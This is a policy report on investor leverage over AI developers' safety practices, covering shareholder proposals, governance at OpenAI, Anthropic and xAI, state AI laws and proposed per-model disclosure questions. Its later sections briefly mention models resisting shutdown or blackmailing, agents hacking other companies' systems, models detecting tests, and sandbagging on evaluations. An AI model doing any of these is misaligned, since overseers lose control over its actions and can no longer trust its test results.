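The filers have submitted the proposal again for Microsoft's December 2026 meeting. Their combined holding has risen from $80 million to more than $300 million, but that is still a very small part of the company, so they depend on persuading much larger shareholders.

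The opioid coalition got many of its best results without a vote, by withdrawing proposals after companies agreed to act. If AI developers have made similar agreements about testing or delaying models, an analysis of votes would miss them. But investors usually announce their successes, and no large developer is known to have made such an agreement to get a proposal withdrawn.

### The case against the proposals

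The SEC has proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8, mainly on the grounds that Congress never gave it the power to decide what shareholders may vote on. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (2026), SEC Chair Paul Atkins says that states should decide this and that the proposals aren't an attempt to silence shareholders. A&O Shearman points out that if the rule exceeds the SEC's authority now, it presumably has for decades.

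The SEC also says that proposals burden companies. It argues that proposals were few and cheap to include when it adopted the rule in 1942, but that companies now spend money and managers' time opposing many more of them, and few win a majority (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8*, 2026). Shopify's board made a similar complaint in 2026, calling a proposal on responsible AI a "solution in search of a problem", and shareholders voted the proposal down (McLauchlan, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*, 2026).

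The cost argument is weak for the largest developers. If each of Alphabet's ten shareholder proposals in 2026 had cost it a hypothetical $1 million, the total would have been about 0.008% of its 2025 profit of $132.2 billion. The argument is stronger for a small company with a small legal department. The proposals' low success rate is also a fair point, though less so at a company whose founders can outvote all other shareholders.

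The SEC also objects that investors file proposals, negotiate and then withdraw them in return for concessions, which it says isn't what the rule was for. It may be right about the rule's original purpose, but bargaining is probably the most promising way for an advisory proposal to change what a company does, because the company agrees to something before anyone votes. A rule that produced only votes would be less useful to investors and wouldn't save companies money.

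Critics also say that proposals serve political ends. Some clearly do, but a filer's politics are a poor reason to reject a request for information that other shareholders want. Conservative groups filed four of Alphabet's ten proposals in 2026, including one on viewpoint diversity and one on politicised content moderation. Progressive and religious investors filed the rest. Shareholders seem able to tell these proposals apart. The viewpoint diversity and content moderation proposals won 0.16% and 0.21% of the vote, while the training-data request, also from a conservative group, won more support than any other AI proposal on the ballot.

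Opponents of the SEC's plan have taken their case to Congress. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) published talking points on 1 December for investors visiting members of Congress. Groups on both sides of American politics file AI proposals, and several would lose that right if the plan went through. One of them, the National Legal and Policy Center, has already begun bargaining with individual companies to keep it.

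## What can investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI demand?

Outside investors in these three companies can demand very little by voting. They can't elect a majority of the directors at any of the three, and Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, have no votes there. Investors who bargain before investing can get more, but the conditions they are known to have won mostly concern growth and corporate structure.

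Anthropic and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, are now publicly traded. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026 and went public in June. Anthropic listed on 19 November, 36 days after Levine's letter asking it to postpone. OpenAI is still private, though its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

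| Company | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 | A trust elects four of the seven, and the founders can decide the other three |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Listed in June 2026 | Elon Musk, through his extra votes |

### Who can outvote whom

The Class A shares that Anthropic sold to the public carry one vote each. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a third class of stock that lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company. Shareholders elect the remaining directors, but the founders' 50.1% counts in these elections too,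 so outside shareholders can't elect any of those directors on their own, even if they all vote together.

Each founder has one vote on how to use their joint share, and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Outside shareholders could therefore decide a question if the founders were deadlocked, but probably not otherwise.

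This arrangement could continue after most of the founders leave. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the founders' share without payment. The trust would still choose most of the board. Directors would move to staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders could replace only some of them each year.

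An investor worried about safety might try to persuade Anthropic's trustees instead. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, but they can replace the directors who could, though others may be able to overrule them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a large majority of stockholders as a check on the trustees, with the required majority growing over time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

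After the offering, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon has no board seat or board observer, and its contract caps its stake. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* gives the cap as 12%, which is below Amazon's reported stake, so the two figures probably count shares differently. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which generally gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

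Amazon, Google and Microsoft have influence over Anthropic through their business with it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue through their cloud services. It must also spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, even if it delays a model or doesn't use the computing power.

OpenAI's investors have no say in appointing its directors. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept about 26% of the business and the power to appoint and remove the whole board. Microsoft held a slightly larger stake but had no board seat. Both percentages have probably fallen since then, because OpenAI has sold more shares.

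The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, attached conditions to OpenAI's reorganisation. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can also stop the release of a model. No investor is known to have obtained safety powers this strong. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company at the time, so the foundation may not be a very independent check. If OpenAI's structure gets in the way of an IPO, one critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

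Musk's control of SpaceX is simpler. Before it bought xAI, SpaceX told the US communications regulator that he owned about 42% of its shares and held about 79% of the votes. In June it raised at most $85.7 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, so it sold about 5% of the company, and Musk is very unlikely to have lost his voting majority. SpaceX is also incorporated and headquartered in Texas, so it can opt in to the state's limits on shareholder proposals.

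SpaceX could also respond to investors who ask about AI safety by arguing that a safety problem at xAI is too small to matter to its shareholders. Most of them bought a rocket and satellite business, and xAI made up about a fifth of the combined company's value when the two merged. A serious enough accident would still matter a good deal to shareholders.

### What private investors find out

Investors in private companies negotiate for information rights. Standard American venture capital contracts give the larger shareholders annual and quarterly accounts, a budget, and usually the right to inspect the company's records. Some shareholders can also send an observer, who attends board meetings without voting and has to leave when the directors discuss certain matters. These standard terms are about money, so an investor could ask for the results of safety tests but would have to negotiate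 for them separately.

In return, the investor promises to keep the information confidential. An investor who learned that a dangerous-capability test had gone badly could raise it with the company but couldn't warn the public or, usually, the other shareholders. The mining investors wanted answers that anyone could check, whereas a private investor might get a better answer but be unable to show it to anyone who could verify it.

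Even directors may not learn what they need to know. Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but an investor with fewer rights than a director is unlikely to be better informed. Microsoft got an observer on OpenAI's board after that dispute and gave up the position in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its relationship with the company.

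Outsiders had to piece together what they knew about private developers from other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic, none of which Anthropic had made.

Pension funds often invest through venture funds, which means they can demand even less. The venture fund owns the shares, receives the information and casts any votes, while the pension fund usually sees little more than an estimate of what its investment is worth. The pension fund's indirect stake is also small. If it supplies 5% of a venture fund that owns 1% of a developer, that stake is 0.05%. It could ask the venture fund's managers to raise a safety question, but the managers depend on the developer inviting them into its next funding round and may not want to annoy it.

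Public pension funds and universities have a particular difficulty because open-records laws can force them to publish what they know. In 2003 the venture firm Sequoia Capital, which had plenty of other willing investors, barred the University of California from its new funds after the university had to disclose how its venture fund investments were performing.

### Investors whom a developer can replace

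A developer can choose among investors when they offer more money than it wants to raise. If it wants $10 billion and investors offer $30 billion, it can turn down $20 billion from those who demand the most and still raise the full amount. If an investor insists on seeing safety tests and loses its place to one who doesn't ask, its demand doesn't improve safety.

OpenAI used this advantage in 2024, when it reportedly asked investors in a $6.6 billion round not to fund rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. Altman later denied under oath that OpenAI had imposed a general ban, but said it had told investors they would lose access to its confidential information if they made active investments in competitors. Investors might instead have used the round to set conditions on their funding.

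Anthropic's IPO tested the idea that investors have the most influence when a company wants new capital. Levine and SOC Investment Group had called for a postponement, but Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic easily replaced any investors who stayed away because of safety, and the shares opened 34% above the offering price.

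At the offer price, Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and other shares not yet issued, compared with the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. Worries about safety or control might explain part of the difference. But Anthropic's growth had also slowed over the summer, and its share price on the first day brought the valuation back to about $2 trillion, so any discount for safety was probably small or short-lived.

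Investor demand for these companies' shares can also fall. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, il round da 20 miliardi frena dopo l'IPO di Anthropic* reports that OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion round since Anthropic's listing and has accepted a lower valuation. This is the only source for the claim, but if it is right, OpenAI's prospective investors have an unusually good chance to make demands, though they may only ask for cheaper shares.

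Large investors have attached conditions to their money before. Amazon agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as it reaches targets for computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. These conditions reward Anthropic for growing faster and don't concern safety, but they show that investors can write milestones into a contract. An investor with as much money could make a payment depend on an outside evaluator completing a set of tests.

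### When directors can put a mission before profit

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities because of this purpose, even when doing so hurts the near-term value of their shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

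This makes it hard for directors to tell an investor that their duty to shareholders prevents them from spending more on safety or delaying a model. But the benefit is limited, because American courts already give directors of ordinary companies a lot of freedom to decide what is good for the business. The charter also permits caution but doesn't require any particular precaution. Directors can cite the mission when they reject a safety request, for example by arguing that publishing the details of a test might help an attacker, or that a cautious developer that falls behind will have less influence over the industry.

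Shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and Anthropic's listing made it much easier to qualify. In a private public benefit corporation, shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the IPO price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion, so the $2 million minimum now applies, and many pension funds can meet it.

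Shareholders who sued over how a board balanced profit against safety would probably lose. Delaware law protects such a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested, and if the decision wasn't so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that had read the safety test results and released the model anyway would usually meet this standard. People who don't own shares can't sue under this rule, even if the model harms them.

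A company can also drop its public benefit status. xAI started in Nevada as a public benefit corporation but no longer was one by May 2024. It made no announcement, and CNBC reported the change only in August 2025.

### Which way investors have pushed

In the best-known case of investors intervening at an AI developer, they defended a chief executive against his board. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Thrive Capital, which was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion, joined Microsoft and other investors in pressing for Altman's return. Some investors looked into suing the board.

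OpenAI's investors had no power to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman, because the board owed its duties to the non-profit's mission. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

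The employees may have mattered more than the investors, although the influence of the two groups was hard to separate. The employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many stood to gain from Thrive's purchase. It is also unclear how much the dismissal had to do with safety. Toner's account suggests that safety was part of it, but the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore good evidence that investors can exert great pressure without votes, but weaker evidence that they opposed caution.

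Investors in the next rounds pushed more clearly against non-profit control. Those in the 2024 round could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round that could fall to $20 billion if the restructuring wasn't complete by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general. SoftBank still went ahead with the full investment. Investors therefore accepted non-profit control once public officials insisted on it, and they might have accepted other safeguards if anyone had required them.

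In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a risk to the defence supply chain. Reuters reported in March that some investors were urging Anthropic to calm the dispute. Calming it didn't necessarily mean dropping the restrictions, but investors could lose money if the company kept them. Anthropic kept the restrictions and sued the government.

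There are few good examples of funders pressing AI developers for caution, and the clearest involves a donor rather than an investor. In 2017 the American foundation Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to influence its approach to safety and governance. The seat gave him more access than a letter would have. But OpenAI soon needed far more money than the foundation had offered, and in 2019 it took a first investment of $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and nobody has publicly linked the delay of any model to his time there.

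Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint safety board to review major releases, which could have been a model for other investors. But in 2024 Microsoft confirmed to the New York Times that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

This record may understate how often investors ask for caution, because a private request that succeeds may never become public. Journalists are also more likely to notice a fight over a chief executive than an extra month of testing. But the known cases are fairly consistent. Investors who wanted growth or a new structure could withhold billions of dollars, while those who wanted Anthropic to postpone its IPO could only decline to buy shares that others were happy to buy.

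### What Anthropic had to publish to go public

Going public forced Anthropic to publish information that critics had been requesting for years. The main complaint in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was that outsiders couldn't tell whether stockholders could overrule the trust, because Anthropic hadn't published the details. The company filed the trust agreement with the SEC in October 2026, along with the founders' agreement, the investors' rights agreement and its largest financing contracts. But companies may redact terms that are confidential and not material, and Anthropic redacted its computing prices and Google's revenue targets.

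Almost a third of Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing describes risks. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These are mostly general warnings, and a reader can't check a statement that something could happen. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating control of its models as a fairly ordinary problem.

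Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect the company, since an investor who loses money on a risk described in the prospectus will find it harder to complain. More usefully, Anthropic said the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure against, International Business Times reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. If no insurer will cover the worst accidents, Anthropic won't face higher premiums for being careless about them.

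The law on prospectuses is stricter than the law on most other company statements. If a prospectus contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue if the prospectus omits a material fact that the rules required, whereas the Macquarie decision bars suits over silence alone under the main anti-fraud rule. The directors and underwriters are liable too unless they can show that they investigated properly. The 22 banks that sold Anthropic's shares therefore had a reason to check what the company said about safety, and more power than any pension fund to demand the evidence.

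Under this liability, a buyer can recover at most the difference between the offer price and the shares' later value, so there is nothing to claim while the shares stay above $83. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that buyers must also show that their particular shares came from the registered offering. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, so someone who bought on the exchange may be unable to prove that a share came from the offering and not from an employee.

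As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish quarterly accounts, which its chief executive and finance chief have to certify. It must also report certain important events within four business days, including any material cyberattack. No equivalent rule covers a model that escapes its restrictions or fails a safety test, so Anthropic has to decide whether such an event matters enough to shareholders to report. American mine owners, by contrast, must report every imminent danger order.

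Amodei used the listing to promise that Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe, and that it won't bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The $79.4 billion that Anthropic expected to receive makes a delay easier to afford, and the founders' votes would let him ignore shareholders who objected to one, as well as those who thought he was moving too fast. The promise includes no test or date, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

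Many new shareholders will have had no choice about buying. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on that exchange, after 15 trading days, around 10 December. Funds that track the index would then have to buy the shares, whatever they think of the company's safety record. A pension fund that declined to take part in the IPO could still own part of the company through an index fund.

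New shareholders will also have to wait before they can file a proposal. The current federal rule requires them to have owned shares for at least a year, and those who have owned them for only a year must hold at least $25,000 worth. Nobody who first bought in the IPO can qualify before November 2027, and the SEC may have abolished the rule by then. In the meantime, new shareholders can write to the company, ask questions on its results calls, and vote against directors, though the founders have already chosen them.

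## What would a specific safety request to an AI developer ask?

Investors making a specific safety request would ask about one model at a time, with questions whose answers an outsider could check. AI developers already publish long safety documents, and new laws require them to publish more, so investors would gain little by asking for another policy. They would learn more by asking about what those documents leave out, such as whether the promised safeguards were running on the day a model went on sale.

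### What developers already publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that have published a safety framework (their rules for handling dangerous capabilities) since a 2024 summit in Seoul. Most large developers also publish a system card with each new model. The card reports the model's test results and can run to more than a hundred pages. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain how its safeguards are meant to contain it.

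AI developers publish more about their safety tests than mining companies published about their dams before 2019. But each developer decides which tests to run and how to describe them, and it can break its promise to publish the results. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main rules, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could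 contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators had originally set the maximum at $10 million.

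A new office in New York's financial regulator will administer the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*), while California generally allows 15 days.

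Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its most important requirement, that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, starts in 2028. Neither of the other two states requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of these models and no financial conflict of interest, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries of test results, so that outsiders can check claims more easily (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

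The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the office their safety frameworks.

| Law | Must a named executive sign? | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | No known requirement | $1 million per violation |
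| New York, from January 2027 | No known requirement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | No known requirement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | No known requirement | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state fines are tiny for the largest developers. A $1 million fine is about 0.001% of what Anthropic expected to receive from its IPO. The European penalty for giving the European Commission misleading information in response to a request could hurt. At 3% of revenue, it would be $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue.

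Investors can't use the state laws to sue over a false statement. New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits, and California leaves the fines to its attorney general, according to Wilson Sonsini. Investors would have to rely on securities law, which protects them only if the statement was material to the value of their shares.

Liability could also make companies say less. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argued that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The law requires certain documents, so developers can't go completely silent. But they can still say less in interviews, blog posts and replies to investors, which the law doesn't require.

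Much of what developers must report goes only to officials. Developers send California a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and the state doesn't have to publish it. From 2027 California will publish annual reports on safety incidents, but the reports will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, according to DLA Piper (2025). The federal government reviews some models before release but has kept its evaluation framework from the public (Fortune, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Investors who want to know about a particular model will have to ask the company.

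Congress might also weaken the state laws. A House bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force, but she had not released the full text by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Investors could keep asking their questions even if the bill passed.

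### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives who signed as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign.

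Under the one-page accord, each company should monitor what its models can do and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work and report to an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord isn't legally enforceable and doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way of testing.

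On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. In January, investors can check the first deadline by asking each company who its auditor is and when it signed the contract. They can also ask whether it will publish the auditor's findings, which no signatory is known to have promised.

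Senior executives signed the accord, whereas the four laws don't seem to require them to sign safety documents. But they signed a promise about the future. An executive takes a bigger risk by signing a statement that a named auditor examined a named model on a certain date, because the auditor can deny it.

Besides disclosure, the lead sponsors of the three state laws want developers to agree among themselves on a pace of development that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Outsiders would need precise facts about each model to verify such an agreement, so a good set of questions would be useful for that too.

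### What the documents leave out

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. A researcher scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying each other.

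The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers describe as aspirational. They scored what the frameworks promise rather than what companies do. SaferAI helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42. The rankings also depend on the method. Meta ranked just ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers scored.

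Their finding about vague wording is more reliable, because they published the quotations behind each score. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. Such wording is hard to violate, which also makes it hard for California to fine a developer for breaking its own framework.

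In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider group, made up of the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They searched 539 of the companies' public documents for any mention of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 32% mentioned none. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 mentioned none, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

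They then compared the risks that companies mentioned with those that 272 experts had judged most severe, and found no clear relationship. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the largest 100 companies, 11 mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment, where AI systems act against the goals of their designers or users. None of the 100 mentioned the risk of developers racing each other at the expense of safety.

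The study didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private when the researchers chose their sample. Anthropic's later IPO filing would have counted as mentioning misalignment. A company can also manage a risk well without mentioning it. But the results suggest that companies will mention the more familiar risks if investors let them choose, so a request should name the dangers it is about.

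Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international reporting scheme, had a similar problem. It asked open-ended questions, and reviewers found the first 24 organisations' answers too general to compare or verify. The organisers switched to structured questions in May 2026 but still don't ask which risk each measure addresses.

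In the third study, Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had warned investors about a type of AI risk before it caused harm. They used AI models to label 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 SEC filings by type of risk, and a human coder who checked samples mostly agreed with the labels. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after. In half of these cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

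The filings covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. This fits the law's financial test of materiality, so universal owners can't rely on securities filings to learn about harms that fall outside the company.

The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the study counted even a very general warning as disclosure, and companies gave details of the incident in only about 1% of cases. The study also left out private developers, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

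Some companies did change their conduct after an incident. Cruise, for example, recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than disclosure.

### An illustration: eight questions about each model

The table adapts the mining investors' questions about each dam into questions about each AI model. These questions are illustrative, and no investor is known to have sent them to a developer. The last column shows how much of each answer California already requires large developers to publish.

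| Question | What could show the answer false | Already public under California law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. When did the last test for dangerous capabilities end, who ran it, and did they test the version now on sale? | The tester gives a different date or version | A summary of the tests |
| 2. What did the model score, and which threshold in your framework did it reach? | An outside laboratory repeats the test and gets a much higher score | A summary of the results |
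| 3. Which safeguards did your framework require at that threshold, and which were missing on the day of release? | An auditor finds that a safeguard listed as running was switched off | Steps taken to follow the framework |
| 4. How many times in the past year did the model use a system, account or data without permission? | The owner of an affected system reports an incident missing from the count | Anonymised reports on the gravest incidents, from 2027 |
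| 5. Which outside reviewer examined the model, and which of their recommendations have you not carried out? | The reviewer names another recommendation | How far outside evaluators took part |
| 6. Did the model show signs of recognising that it was in a test, and did its behaviour change? | Outside testers get hold of test records that show signs the company denied | Nothing specific |
| 7. Do you use a more capable model inside the company, and when did you last test it? | An employee, or a later system card, reveals a model that the company left out | Nothing, though the state gets a summary |
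| 8. Which executive has read the evidence for these answers and takes responsibility for them? | Emails in a lawsuit show that the executive never received the evidence | Nothing |

Question 4 is deliberately broader than the law. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that in California a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model's deception counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, models that can carry out tasks with software tools, had hacked into other companies' systems. A break-in like that could fall outside both definitions if nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer.

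Without Question 7, a developer could answer every question about the models it sells and leave out a more dangerous model that its own staff use every day. The mining investors guarded against a similar omission when they insisted that companies report dams in joint ventures they didn't run.

The answers to questions 6 and 7 are the hardest for an outsider to contradict, because the company holds most of the evidence. California's law helps a little by protecting some employees who report serious dangers. A different score on question 2 wouldn't prove that anyone lied, since giving a model more attempts or better tools often raises its score. The company should therefore describe its method along with the result.

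Suppose a developer's chief executive signed this answer: "Our staff finished testing version 4.1 on 2 March. We released version 4.2 on 20 March. Two of the nine safeguards our framework requires were not running until 5 April." Readers would learn that the company had reported no test of the version it sold, and had sold it for 16 days without two of the safeguards it had promised. Investors could vote against the directors responsible, and customers could ask for refunds.

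The chief executive in this example has probably admitted breaking the law, because a large developer in California must comply with its own framework. A company might refuse to answer to avoid such an admission, so investors should expect the most refusals on question 3.

### Where the comparison with dams is weak

Unlike a dam, which stays in place for decades, an AI model may change every month, so an answer about it could be out of date before investors read it. California requires a new report whenever a developer substantially modifies a model, but lets the developer define in its own framework what counts as substantial. Investors could instead ask for a new answer each time the company retrains a model or gives it new tools.

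Answering these eight questions for each version wouldn't be much work. A developer that released ten versions a year would have to give 80 answers, mostly from records it should already have. By comparison, the mining companies whose answers Franks and colleagues analysed had about 16 dams each, so 20 questions per dam came to roughly 330 answers.

A bigger problem is that AI models have no agreed measure of safety like the factor of safety used for dams. Each developer sets its own thresholds, and a careless one could set them so high that its models never reach them, while still answering question 2 truthfully.

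If developers published the score as well as the threshold, other experts could say if they thought the threshold was too high. Even without a common measure, investors can check whether a company has kept its own promises. The mining companies' answers were informative without a common hazard rating, but only because they included a simple fact, how each dam was built. Nobody yet knows which simple facts about a model best predict an accident. Until researchers find out, investors can learn from the answers whether a developer is careful and keeps its word, but not how dangerous its models are.

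Some answers could help an attacker, such as which safeguard is switched off or which test question got a model to explain how to make a weapon. The company could publish the number of missing safeguards immediately and name them once they are working. It could also give the sensitive details to an auditor, who would confirm publicly that they match the published answer. California already lets developers redact trade secrets and security information if they explain the type of redaction and keep the full text for five years. The security concern covers only a few details, and hardly applies to the date of a test or the name of a reviewer.

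Unlike a dam, an AI model can also behave differently when somebody tests it. It may do worse on a test of dangerous capabilities than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. An executive could then honestly sign a reassuring result that was wrong, and the good-faith exception would probably protect the company from a fine.

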